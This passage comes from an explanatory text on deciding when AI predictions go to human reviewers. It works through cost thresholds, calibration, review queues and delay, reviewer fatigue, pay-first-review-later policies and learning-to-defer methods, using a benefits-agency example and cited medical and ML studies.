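Doctors alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and the network alone 4%. The best division of images between them had an error rate of about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from giving doctors the images that the network handled badly. The rest came from using the time doctors saved to get several opinions on each image left to them and take the majority decision. A hospital that used triage to cut staff instead would lose the gain from those extra opinions.

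Ranking by the network's uncertainty alone also beat doctors and full automation, though by less. Ranking by the true error rates did much better than either method. No hospital could do that without knowing the right diagnoses in advance, but the gap suggests that predicting errors better might help more than making the diagnostic network slightly more accurate.

Raghu and colleagues also considered the case where people judge a machine's error to be worse than a doctor's. They multiplied machine errors by a weight λ and minimised the weighted total. Even a large λ does not rule out automation, because the network made no errors on the 35% of images where it was most certain, and ranking by the two predicted error rates raised that share to 44%. The weighted error on those images is zero for any λ, so they should go to the machine.

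The benefits example is similar. If the agency counted each machine error ten times, it would pay claims without review only if they scored below 0.018 and stop them without review only if they scored above 0.997. It would keep paying the group of 9,255 claims automatically until λ reached about 28.

The argument for a very large λ is weaker than it looks, because a sample with no errors doesn't prove the true error rate is zero. Lonkar gives the standard 95% upper limit on the error rate after n independent cases without an error, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For a hypothetical 700 images, the limit is 0.43%. With λ at 100, that would count the same as a 43% error rate among doctors. Raghu and colleagues also used the same images to find the edge of the error-free group and to measure the group. On a second dataset, with noisier labels, two early mistakes in one of three training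 runs cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%.

An institution can use the same bound to decide how many cases to check before it stops reviewing a group. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends about 3/q audits that find no errors, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. By the thresholds for the 4% caseworker, the agency would need about 18 audited claims with none invalid before paying a group automatically, and about 88 with none valid before stopping one. It would need more if the claims share an employer or a form, because such claims are not independent.

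### Adding prices to triage

The retinopathy study counted both kinds of diagnostic error equally and treated doctors' time as fixed, with no charge for using it. Later researchers added unequal error costs and a charge for each review, and others trained the deferral rule itself from data. Yu and colleagues tested a rule with a review charge on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will exceed 18°C on a given day, a temperature that can harm salmon. For illustration, they assumed that a missed warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as 3. With a perfect reviewer, a day that the model calls safe should then go to an expert only if the model's chance of error is above 1%, and a day that it calls warm only if that chance is above 33%.

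On 1,208 test days, the learned rule cost the equivalent of 0.567 reviews per day, 78% less than the model working alone. Most of that saving was possible without experts, by changing the model's threshold. The model alone used a threshold of 0.5, which is far too high when a miss costs 33 times as much as a false alarm. With a threshold based on the costs and no review, its cost fell to 0.596 per day. The experts' contribution should therefore be measured by comparing 0.596 with the learned rule's 0.567, or with the 0.416 achieved by a simpler rule that used the model's own confidence.

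The learned rule compares review only with the model's answer at the 0.5 threshold, so it leaves out the option of raising an alarm automatically at a lower probability. This omission is more serious when reviewers are poor. With simulated experts who were right 70% of the time, the rule cost 1.994 per day when it assumed perfect experts and 1.563 when given their actual accuracy, compared with 0.596 for the automatic system. For each case, an institution should compare the expected costs of review, an automatic alarm and no alarm.

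The study also shows that costly cases are not necessarily uncertain ones. The learned rule sent experts the days on which a miss would be expensive, and the model was about as accurate on those days (93.05%) as on all test days (92.7%). Experts therefore had to be right on more than 93.05% of them to raise overall accuracy. In simulations, experts who were 90% accurate lowered it to 91.3%, and experts who were 95% accurate raised it to 93.6%. An institution may reasonably accept the lower accuracy if the remaining errors cost less.

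### When the scores are wrong

All these rules treat the score as a calibrated probability. If it isn't calibrated, the boundaries of 0.167 and 0.966 still apply to the true probability, but not to the score. With overconfident scores, the agency can skip reviews that would reduce its expected costs. If 20% of claims scored 0.05 are invalid, it would pay them at an expected cost of 100 euros each, when reviewing them would cost 82. If only 90% of claims scored 0.97 are invalid, it would stop them at an expected cost of 150 euros each, when reviewing them would cost 54. Underconfident scores can lead to unnecessary reviews. If 8% of claims scored 0.20 are invalid, the agency would review them at an expected cost of 86.80 euros each, when paying them without review would cost 40.

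A wrong probability adds cost only where it changes the action, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out in comparing ways of combining two probability reports. For example, a group of claims scored at 0.30 when 60% are invalid goes to a caseworker at either probability. The score therefore needs to be well calibrated near the two boundaries, and a calibration figure averaged over all scores can miss a problem there.

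*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) measures the cost of miscalibration in models that choose among options described in text. One test used short user requests in Portuguese, each with five possible meanings. If a wrong automatic action costs as much as ten reviews, the model should act without review only when its confidence is above 90%. Under this rule, a multilingual model called Laya, using its original scores, had an average cost of 0.99 reviews per request. Temperature scaling, which makes all the scores more or less extreme by a single factor fitted on separate data, reduced this to 0.79. When an error cost as much as 100 reviews, temperature scaling reduced the average cost from 3.04 to 1.28.

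Sending every request to a perfect reviewer would cost exactly 1, so the uncorrected model was almost useless at the lower error cost. At the higher error cost, the institution would have done better to ignore the model, even after recalibration.

A single correction for all scores may also fail at extreme scores, where a high error cost places the threshold. For an English version of Laya at the 100-to-1 ratio, scaling raised the cost from 0.83 to 1.01, but this could be chance because it reflects five wrong actions instead of one among 1,000 requests. Choosing the cutoff by experiment, as Elkan suggested, also has to rely on few errors. For a version of Laya trained further on such requests, the cutoff with the lowest cost on one half of the data had a cost of 0.90 on the other half, compared with 0.59 for the cutoff from the formula.

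Yu and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Their learned estimate of error ranked days by risk slightly better than plain confidence did, but led to a higher cost (0.567 compared with 0.416). It had to locate a 1% risk using 1,195 training days, of which about 8% were errors, and it sent 44% of days to experts instead of 31%. On a deliberately overconfident model, the learned estimate cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566. It beat plain confidence on six of 12 other models. Recalibrating the confidence separately for warm and safe predictions also did so on six. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from correcting the scores rather than from the learned estimate's extra information, so an institution should try recalibration first.

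Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, simulate a medical workflow with two thresholds. They calculate the thresholds from formulas if the scores are calibrated and manual review is error-free, and otherwise tune them on validation data. An agency that tunes its thresholds can judge each change by the number of extra reviews per wrong action avoided, a ratio Brom proposes. If a wider review zone adds 40 reviews and prevents two errors, each avoided error takes 20 reviews, which cost 600 euros. That is worth spending to avoid wrongly stopping a claim, but not to avoid wrongly paying one.

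A false belief about the overall error rate can do as much damage as bad scores. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment in which the reviewing model received a prompt that put the share of faulty drafts at 3%, when the true figure was 30%. The model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, whereas it looked something up in every review when the prompt gave the true rate. Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per draft but led to an expected 135 minutes of work later.

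Overconfidence tends to be worst on unfamiliar cases, where review is most needed. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical models that answer questions about images, found that the baseline models were so confident on unfamiliar datasets that most of their errors never reached a reviewer at moderate thresholds. Calibration may also fail to carry over between similar populations. Brom set a threshold on English requests so that a commercial model called Jev would be right on 95% of the requests it settled alone. Jev reliably met that target in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

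Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. The rule based on the model's confidence sent at most 36% of days to experts and did not have the lowest cost at any station. A separate check compared each day's measurements with the training data and flagged every day at every station as unfamiliar, so experts reviewed them all. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, assuming that the experts made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

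## Delay, queues and decisions that can be reversed

The rules for reviewing a single case treat a deferred claim as if a caseworker looked at it immediately. In practice the claim waits, and a claimant waiting for money may fall behind on rent. Suppose a review takes five days and each day of waiting costs 10 euros. The delay then adds 50 euros to the expected cost of sending a claim to the caseworker, raising it from 90 − 40p to 140 − 40p.

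With delay, paying a claim costs the same as reviewing it at p = 140 / 540, or 0.259, and stopping it costs the same as reviewing it at p = 1,360 / 1,460, or 0.932. The review zone, which ran from 0.167 to 0.966 without delay, shrinks at both ends. A claim scored at 0.20 is no longer worth reviewing, because the review costs 132 euros and paying the claim costs 100, so the agency should pay it.

The same figures show how long each kind of claim can wait for review. Without delay, reviewing a claim in the 30% group saves 72 euros, so review stops being worthwhile after about seven days. In the 76% group it saves 297 euros and remains worthwhile for almost 30 days. After 31.5 days, no claim is worth reviewing.

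These limits assume that waiting costs the same whether or not the claim is valid. If only a valid claimant's wait counts as a loss, the expected delay cost is 50 × (1 − p), and the review zone runs from 0.237 to 0.965. The upper limit then barely changes from its original value, because few claims with such high scores are valid. In a hospital, delay usually does most harm to patients who are ill, so the lower limit would barely change instead, because few patients with such low scores are ill.

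### The cost of joining a queue

A fixed price of 50 euros leaves out the delay to other claims in the queue. Suppose caseworkers finish 20 reviews a day, 100 claims are waiting, and 10 more join each day. A newly deferred claim waits five days, but it also makes the queue one claim longer than it would otherwise be until the queue next empties. The queue shrinks by 10 claims a day and takes 10 days to empty, so the deferral adds 10 days of waiting in total, at a cost of 100 euros.

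If 19 claims join each day instead, the newly deferred claim still waits five days. The queue now shrinks by only one claim a day, however, and takes 100 days to empty. The deferral adds 100 days of waiting, at a cost of 1,000 euros, and other claimants bear 950 of them. Ignoring random variation, the delay cost of one more deferral is

daily cost × claims waiting / (reviews finished per day − claims joining per day).

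An agency that counts only each claim's own wait, and not the delay it causes other claims, will defer too many claims when its caseworkers are nearly fully occupied. If deferring one more claim adds 1,000 euros in delay costs, the agency should defer none, since review saves at most 315 euros before delay is counted. But if it stopped deferring claims, the queue would empty in five days and the delay cost would fall again. The agency therefore has to work out today's and tomorrow's rules together, because the right rule for today depends on the one it will follow tomorrow.

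### A threshold that falls as the backlog grows

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, solve this problem for a language model that answers questions with the help of experts. In each round a question may arrive, and the model produces an answer and a confidence level. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to the experts' queue. The queue has a maximum length, and when it is full the system has to accept the answer. There are three costs:

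- a holding cost for every question in the queue, charged each round
- a review cost for every question sent to the experts
- an error cost for every wrong answer that the system accepts.

After the last round, the experts clear the remaining queue, and the holding cost of doing so counts too.

The central quantity is the marginal cost of deferral, M, which is the review cost plus the expected increase in future costs from adding one more question to the queue. Those future costs include longer waits and the risk that the queue is full when a more doubtful question arrives. The calculation works backwards from the final round because the cost of a longer queue now depends on the best decisions in later rounds.

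The best policy follows Lonkar's condition for a perfect reviewer, with M in place of a fixed review cost. If h is the model's accuracy at a given confidence level and c_e is the error cost, the system should defer the question when

h < 1 − M / c_e.

Saketos and colleagues prove that M never falls as the queue gets longer, so the accuracy threshold never rises. The system can therefore send a question to the experts when they are free but accept the machine's answer to the same question when they are busy.

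Their main experiments set the error cost at 1, the review cost at 0.25 and the holding cost at 0.03 per round. The queue holds at most eight questions, and the experts finish one in any round with probability 0.35. Applying the formulas to the final round gives these thresholds:

| Questions already waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
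| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

If the experts answered immediately, the threshold would be 75% throughout. In earlier rounds the thresholds are no higher than those in the table, because more questions are still to come.

### Learning the model's accuracy from a slow queue

An institution often does not know h at the start. In this model it can learn h only from completed reviews, because it never finds out whether an accepted answer was right and finds out about a deferred one only after the wait. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a related problem in which the classifier is still learning.

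KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, starts by assuming that the model is always wrong. For each confidence level, it then uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews completed so far, and applies the best policy for that estimate. The model therefore looks unreliable at levels with little evidence, so decisions at those levels tend to go to the experts, whose reviews supply the missing evidence. The policy also accounts for the backlog, so it sends fewer of these decisions to the experts when the queue is long.

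The caution guards against being misled by early good luck. If an algorithm used the plain average instead, and the model got its first few reviewed answers right by luck, the algorithm would start accepting its answers. It would then receive no more reviews at that level and might never detect the mistake. The algorithm would correct for early bad luck, because it would keep deferring and collect more reviews.

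Regret is the expected extra cost compared with a policy given every accuracy from the start. With K confidence levels and T questions, the regret of KL-PBD grows at most in proportion to √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many questions would raise this bound about tenfold, so the bound per question would fall by about 90%. If every accuracy is clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Saketos and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

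The tests of the algorithm used MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and NuminaMath. Small Qwen language models answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as the confidence level. The table gives the average extra cost after 100,000 questions for the 4-billion-parameter model, where 1 is the cost of one wrong answer. KL-PBD+ is a variant of the algorithm that needs less evidence before it accepts an answer.

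| Rule | MedMCQA | NuminaMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+ | 40 | 108 | 35 |
| Plain average of past reviews | 2,237 | 1,057 | 426 |
| Agreement taken as the true accuracy | 2,579 | 232 | 256 |
| Learning that ignores the queue | 7,611 | 7,647 | 224 |

On MedMCQA, agreement was almost useless as a measure of confidence. Accuracy barely changed with agreement below 100%, and even when all 20 answers agreed, the model was right only 79% of the time. Trusting agreement without any learning therefore led to high costs. On NuminaMath, agreement was more informative, and the same approach had a lower cost than KL-PBD over this period. An institution with well-calibrated scores may gain little from relearning them.

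Ignoring the queue was the most harmful mistake on two of the three sets. It did much less harm on GSM8K, where the model was right 95% of the time and rarely needed an expert. In a separate MedMCQA experiment, when the chance of finishing a review in each round fell to 0.2, the queue was full in 41% to 56% of rounds under rules that ignored it. When the experts finished every review before the next round, accounting for the queue brought no benefit.

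In simulations with invented accuracies and an error cost of 2, raising the holding cost from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the share of questions sent to experts from 50% to 23%. The average queue shrank from 2.8 questions to 0.2, but the share of correct final answers fell from 91% to 81%. An institution that wants shorter waits therefore has to accept more machine errors or pay for faster review.

All these results assume that the experts are always right. The experiments used the answer key in place of people, and a random draw decided how many reviews were finished in each round. A constant expert error rate would be simple to add to the decision rule. With an error cost of 1, experts who were wrong 4% of the time would add 0.04 to the cost of each deferral, which is more than the cost of one round of holding. The effect on learning is harder to account for, because the algorithm would mark a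 correct answer as wrong whenever the expert was mistaken.

### Reviewers who err more under load

A reviewer's error rate may also rise with the number of cases they receive. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) let the miss and false-alarm rates depend on the task load, the number of cases referred in a fixed period.

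Their method first assumes a load, say six cases. The error rates are fixed at that load, so the system can rank the cases by expected saving and add up the six largest savings. It repeats this for every load and chooses the load with the largest total. One more referral can lower the total even if that case is worth reviewing, because it makes the reviewer less accurate on all the others.

Suppose the benefits agency has 20 claims from the 76% group and 10 from the 30% group on one day. Reviewing only the 76% group, at a 4% error rate, saves 5,949 euros before counting the cost of delay. If reviewing all 30 claims raised the error rate to 10%, the saving would fall to 5,063 euros. The extra ten reviews are worthwhile only if the error rate stays below about 6.7%.

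Kaza and colleagues measured the effect of load by having volunteers classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not, using a decision tree. Anyone who followed the tree perfectly would detect 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of the others. Each volunteer worked through 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. The researchers recruited 28 people and kept the data of the 18 who completed at least 55% of their tasks.

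A simple model came within 10 percentage points of the measured rates. It assumes that people take 12 seconds per object, so they finish 10 in a round, and that the computer labels the rest at random, as it did in the experiment. With 15 objects, the model gives a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Both are worse than the rates for the automatic system in the second experiment, which detected 81% and wrongly flagged 18%.

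So the decline came largely from objects that people did not reach in time, and partly from the choice to label them at random. If the automatic system had labelled them instead, the decline under heavy loads would have been smaller. An institution can apply this by giving unfinished cases a sensible default decision.

The second experiment compared the method with a "blind" policy that referred seven randomly chosen objects from every batch of 30. Fifteen new volunteers each worked under both policies in random order, and 14 provided valid data. The cost was 8 for a false alarm, 12 for a miss and 0 for a referral. The proposed method had a lower average cost, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

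Most of that gain probably came from choosing better cases, because the loads were similar. The blind policy referred 84 objects over 12 rounds, and the proposed method referred between 70 and 100. In simulations, a third policy that kept the load constant but chose the best cases performed almost as well as the full method. An agency could therefore set a fixed number of reviews a day and concentrate on choosing which claims to review.

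The volunteers rested between rounds, so these experiments provide little evidence about fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at a workshop. The share of cancer-free cases that they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If the benefits caseworker's false-alarm rate also rose by 11 percentage points, this would add 165 euros to the cost of reviewing a valid claim, over three times the cost of a five-day wait.

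Most trained deferral rules assume that a reviewer's accuracy is constant. Mou and colleagues instead give the rule the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong decisions, so that it can send fewer cases to someone who is doing badly. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models accuracy as a function of the number of cases already deferred in a session. In one of its assumed curves, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the reviewer warms up, then falls towards 70%. Each deferral after the peak lowers accuracy on later ones, so it has a marginal cost even when nobody is waiting. Both methods outperformed rules that assume constant accuracy, but the tests used simulated reviewers.

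### Queues in radiology departments

Hospitals provide better evidence on real queues, because many use triage software that moves suspicious scans up the radiologists' worklist. A radiologist still reads every scan, so the software changes only the order.

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) compared 11,252 scans for pulmonary embolism from before and after one academic hospital introduced AI triage software. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with an embolism fell by 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6), from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. At nights, weekends and holidays it fell by only 2.8 minutes, which could easily be due to chance.

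A computer model of the queue gave similar savings, 29.6 and 2.1 minutes. It builds on methods from *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024). A new scan arrived every 2.2 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.2 minutes outside them, and reading one took about 6.2 minutes. At those rates, three radiologists are busy 95% of the time in working hours and 64% at other times. Adding a fourth in working hours would lower the 95% to 71%, and the model predicts that the software would then save almost no time.

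The model's predictions matched the measurements, which supports the idea that the cost of delay depends mostly on spare capacity. This evidence is not conclusive, because the study compared two periods instead of assigning the software at random. The researchers also had to drop 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because the recorded times implied that the report was made before the scan had finished.

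An earlier study of head scans, *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021), partly fits the same pattern. Among outpatients, the median delay before a radiologist opened a scan was 35 minutes if the software had flagged a possible brain haemorrhage and 326 minutes if it had not. In the emergency department, where radiologists opened most scans quickly anyway, the medians were 14 minutes for flagged scans and 16 for the rest. Inpatients faced long delays, but their median was 298 minutes whether or not the scan was flagged. One likely reason is that the software flagged 41% of inpatient scans, too many for a flag to move a scan far up the queue.

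When triage software moves one patient up the queue, other patients wait longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulated a fairly busy radiologist whose software looked for blocked brain arteries but not for bleeding around the brain. The benefit to patients with blocked arteries peaked when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without a blockage. At that setting, patients with bleeding waited up to 15 minutes longer on average. With more false positives, the extra wait grew to about 50 minutes and the benefit shrank. A hospital should therefore consider the delay to other urgent patients when it chooses the software's threshold.

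A shorter wait at one stage may not lead to an earlier decision. The LungIMPACT trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), included 93,326 chest X-rays and switched priority for suspicious ones on or off at random each day. The median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with priority and 46 without. When most of the wait lies in later stages, reading the X-ray sooner has little value. Delay cost should therefore cover the time until somebody acts on the decision, which for a benefits agency means the days until the money arrives.

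### Acting first and reviewing later

Holding a claim for review amounts to provisionally denying it, because the claimant goes unpaid in the meantime. The agency could instead provisionally approve the claim by paying at once, having a caseworker check it afterwards, and asking for the money back if the caseworker finds it invalid.

Suppose the agency can recover 80% of a wrong payment, and that wrongly demanding money back from a valid claimant costs 1,500 euros, the same as wrongly stopping the claim. A valid claim then costs 90 euros, the same as a review without delay. For an invalid claim, the agency pays 30 euros for the review. There is a 96% chance that it loses 100 euros and a 4% chance that it loses all 500, which brings the total to 146. The expected cost is

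90 × (1 − p) + 146p = 90 + 56p.

When p is above 0.203, this is less than the 500p cost of paying without review. When p is below 0.521, it is less than the 140 − 40p cost of holding the claim. Paying first and reviewing later is therefore cheapest when p is between about 0.20 and 0.52. The agency should hold the claim when p is between 0.521 and 0.932, and stop it without review when p is higher.

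For the 30% group, paying first costs 106.80 euros per claim, compared with 128 for holding and 150 for paying with no check. For the 76% group, holding is still cheaper, at 109.52 euros compared with 132.67 for paying first. Across all 10,000 claims, paying first in the 30% group lowers the average cost from 11.31 to 10.68 euros.

The result depends heavily on how much of the action the agency can reverse:

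| Share of a wrong payment recovered | Pay first, review later | Hold for review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | 0.259 to 0.932 |
| 70% | 0.227 to 0.347 | 0.347 to 0.932 |
| 80% | 0.203 to 0.521 | 0.521 to 0.932 |
| 90% | 0.183 to 0.935 | never |
| 100% | 0.167 to 0.966 | never |

Below about 60% recovery, paying first is never the cheapest choice. With full recovery, the range where paying first is cheapest is the same as the review zone without delay, because the agency benefits from the review and nobody waits for it. These figures leave out the cost of collecting the debt and the hardship of repaying it. If those came to 50 euros for each invalid claim the caseworker caught, the effect would be the same as recovering 70% instead of 80%.

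Many decisions are harder to delay or reverse. A surgeon can't undo an unnecessary operation, though a doctor can often stop a drug after a few doses. In Inagaki's takeoff example, the crew has no time to hold the decision and may have no way to reverse it, so a person or a machine must have final authority immediately. At the hospital that Thompson and colleagues studied, a trainee could write the first report, and a senior radiologist settled the final diagnosis later.

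Payments can also become harder to recover with time, as people spend the money or move away. If the recoverable share starts at 80% and falls by two percentage points a day, each day's delay in checking a paid claim scored at 0.30 costs about 2.90 euros, compared with 10 euros for a claim on hold. Caseworkers with both kinds in their queue should usually check the held claims first. But they can't leave the paid ones for more than 15 days, because the expected recovery would then no longer cover the cost of the check and its errors.

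## Learning from data when to defer

The review rules so far treat the machine as fixed and assume that caseworkers err equally often on every claim unless they are overloaded. But people are better at some cases than others, and an agency that builds its own system can choose what the machine should be good at. Learning to defer addresses both by training the deferral rule, and often the machine too, on past cases recorded with their features, a person's decision and the right answer.

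### Training the machine for its share of the work

Suppose the agency has 1,000 doubtful claims, 600 with foreign income and 400 with only domestic income, and half of each group is invalid. For now, every error counts the same and review is free. The agency can build a simple model that runs one of two document checks. Checking foreign payslips gives the right answer on 90% of the foreign-income claims and 50% of the domestic ones. Checking the domestic tax register gives the right answer on 90% of the domestic claims and 50% of the foreign-income ones. Caseworkers are right on 95% of the foreign-income claims and 70% of the domestic ones.

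An engineer who trains the model alone will choose the payslip check, because it gets 740 claims right and the register check only 660.

| Arrangement | 600 foreign-income claims | 400 domestic claims | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip check settles every claim | machine, 540 right | machine, 200 right | 740 |
| Payslip check with a confidence cut-off | machine, 540 right | caseworkers, 280 right | 820 |
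| Payslip check, with each group going to whoever is more accurate | caseworkers, 570 right | caseworkers, 280 right | 850 |
| Register check, with each group going to whoever is more accurate | caseworkers, 570 right | machine, 360 right | 930 |

With a confidence cut-off, the machine keeps the foreign-income claims because its confidence in them is 90%, although caseworkers would do better. Comparing the machine's performance with the caseworkers' corrects that mistake, but then every claim goes to the caseworkers. The register check is a worse classifier overall, but it works better alongside caseworkers because it is good at the claims they find hard.

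The difference arises only because the model is limited to one check. A model that could run both would be right on 90% of all claims, and the agency could train it alone, add the comparison afterwards and still reach 930. Training the machine to account for the human reviewer therefore helps most when the model is simple or the data are scarce.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against using it in real systems because the machine will perform worst on the cases it usually defers. If the caseworkers were away for a day, the register check would get 660 of the 1,000 claims right, 80 fewer than the payslip check.

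### The objective

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the goal as one expected cost. Let h(x) be the machine's answer to a case with features x, y the right answer and m the human's answer. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for the h and r that minimise the average of

(1 − r(x)) × cost of h(x) when the truth is y + r(x) × cost of m when the truth is y.

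In the benefits example, the second cost is 30 euros for the review, plus 1,500 or 500 if the caseworker is wrong. For a fixed machine, the best r still defers whenever review has the lower expected cost, but the caseworker's error rates now depend on x. The same expression now also includes h, multiplied by 1 − r(x). A machine error on a deferred case therefore costs nothing, so training can give up accuracy on those cases to gain it on the others.

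In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer, which extends rules like Chow's that assign a fixed penalty to each rejection. They proved that learning to defer reduces to such a rule when the human's loss is the same on every case. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the non-pigmented kind. With a fixed penalty, the model would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should decide them itself despite its uncertainty.

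The researchers tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using a second classifier to simulate the human. In one test, they flipped 30% of the simulated judge's answers on younger defendants, which made the judge less accurate overall than the model. The most accurate system still used both, and it deferred more often on older defendants, where the judge was reliable. But the researchers also gave the simulated judge data on whether each defendant later committed a violent offence. No real judge has this information, and it is part of what the model had to predict, so the size of the gain doesn't indicate what a court could expect.

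### Surrogate losses and consistency

When the objective is a count of errors, it is hard to minimise directly. A small change to one of a network's weights usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Engineers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth formula that stands in for the count. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the real objective, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

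Mozannar and Sontag proved that a loss based on the one in *Predict Responsibly* is not consistent. When they used it to train a network on CIFAR-10, a standard image classification dataset, the network learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, so deferring always looked worse.

Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network assigns a share to each ordinary answer and to deferral, and the shares add up to 1. The loss on one training case is

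−log(share of the right answer) − log(share of deferral),

where the second term counts only if the expert got the case right. Suppose that claims of a certain type are valid 70% of the time and that caseworkers judge 90% of them correctly. Minimising the loss gives shares in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9, which come to 0.368 for "valid", 0.158 for "invalid" and 0.474 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, so the system defers, and it should, because the caseworker is right more often than the machine's best guess. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this works in general.

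The proof assumes a model with unlimited capacity, so it has little bearing on limited models, where joint training matters most. In 200 simulated problems resembling the one-check example, with a linear model and an expert who was strong on one of two groups, the best variant of joint training beat separate training by 6.39 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06). That variant trains the classifier without the cases the expert got right, and it isn't consistent. The consistent version did no better than separate training, because it still used the model's limited capacity on cases the expert could handle.

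The amount of training data can also limit accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, training with the consistent loss on 2,000 images gave 70.12% accuracy, compared with 62.33% for separately trained networks.

A further test used CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty people's answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. The new method raised accuracy from 95.09% to 96.29%, but it sent 48% of the images to the human instead of 21%. Each error avoided required about 23 extra reviews, which would cost about 700 euros at the benefits agency's cost per review. The method was trained as if review were free, so training did not penalise the extra reviews.

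*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the early surrogates lack a property called realizable consistency. If a loss has this property and some permitted combination of machine and deferral rule makes no errors, then minimising the loss leads to an error-free combination, even with limited models. According to Alves and colleagues, a loss that Mozannar and others published in 2023 has this property. Real tasks rarely allow an error-free combination, so the guarantee rarely applies.

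Joint systems can also distribute errors unevenly. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on 24,783 tweets, some of them hateful or offensive. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 0.226 higher than other tweets. The gap was 0.03 for the simulated human and 0.449, about twice the classifier's, for a system that deferred to whichever of the two was more confident. The new loss did not reduce this larger gap significantly. An institution therefore needs to measure error rates by group for the whole system, because it can't infer them from the rates of the parts.

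### Getting usable probabilities

To estimate how likely the expert is to be right, we divide the deferral share from Mozannar and Sontag's network by one minus that share. In the example, 0.474 / 0.526 gives the caseworker's true accuracy of 0.9. But a share above one half gives a probability estimate above 1, and the training doesn't prevent this.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right on 75% of images in five of the CIFAR-10 classes and 20% in the other five. The network's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 on 39.4% of the test images.

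Verma and Nalisnick's alternative trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each answer and another for whether the expert is right. Each classifier's estimate lies between 0 and 1 by construction, and they proved that the new loss is also consistent. The average gap between estimated and actual expert accuracy was 3.01 percentage points, compared with 7.58 for the earlier method after capping its estimates at 1. Overall accuracy on hate speech, galaxy images and skin lesions was at least comparable to the earlier method's. They caution that separate classifiers may work less well when data are scarce or one class is very rare. Both conditions are likely in benefits fraud.

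If an institution only wants the fewest errors, overestimating the reviewer's accuracy often does no harm, because the system only has to identify whether the machine or the reviewer is more likely to be right. When review has a cost, the size of the estimate also matters. For example, if the benefits caseworker's estimated error rate were zero, the system would defer a claim scored at 0.10, even though paying the claim has a lower expected cost once the caseworker's actual errors are counted. Calibrated estimates also let the agency change its review cost or error costs later without retraining the system.

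### Deferral for a model that already exists

Many institutions buy their models and can't retrain them. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a two-stage method for this situation, which keeps the predictor fixed and trains only the deferral rule. The paper gives consistency guarantees for both classification and numerical predictions, such as the amount of a claim.

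In the benefits example, an agency that had already bought the payslip check could reach 850 right decisions this way. It could not reach 930, because no deferral rule can make the payslip check useful on domestic claims. But the agency needs much less from its supplier, because it can learn the deferral rule from the model's scores, a sample of human decisions and the right answers.

CoDoC, which researchers at Google described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, is a well-known medical system of this kind. It is added to an existing diagnostic model and doesn't use the images. From the model's scores, clinicians' readings and the true diagnoses of past patients, it learns the score ranges in which the clinician is more reliable than the model. On mammograms from a British screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers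 and 66% less work for clinicians. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

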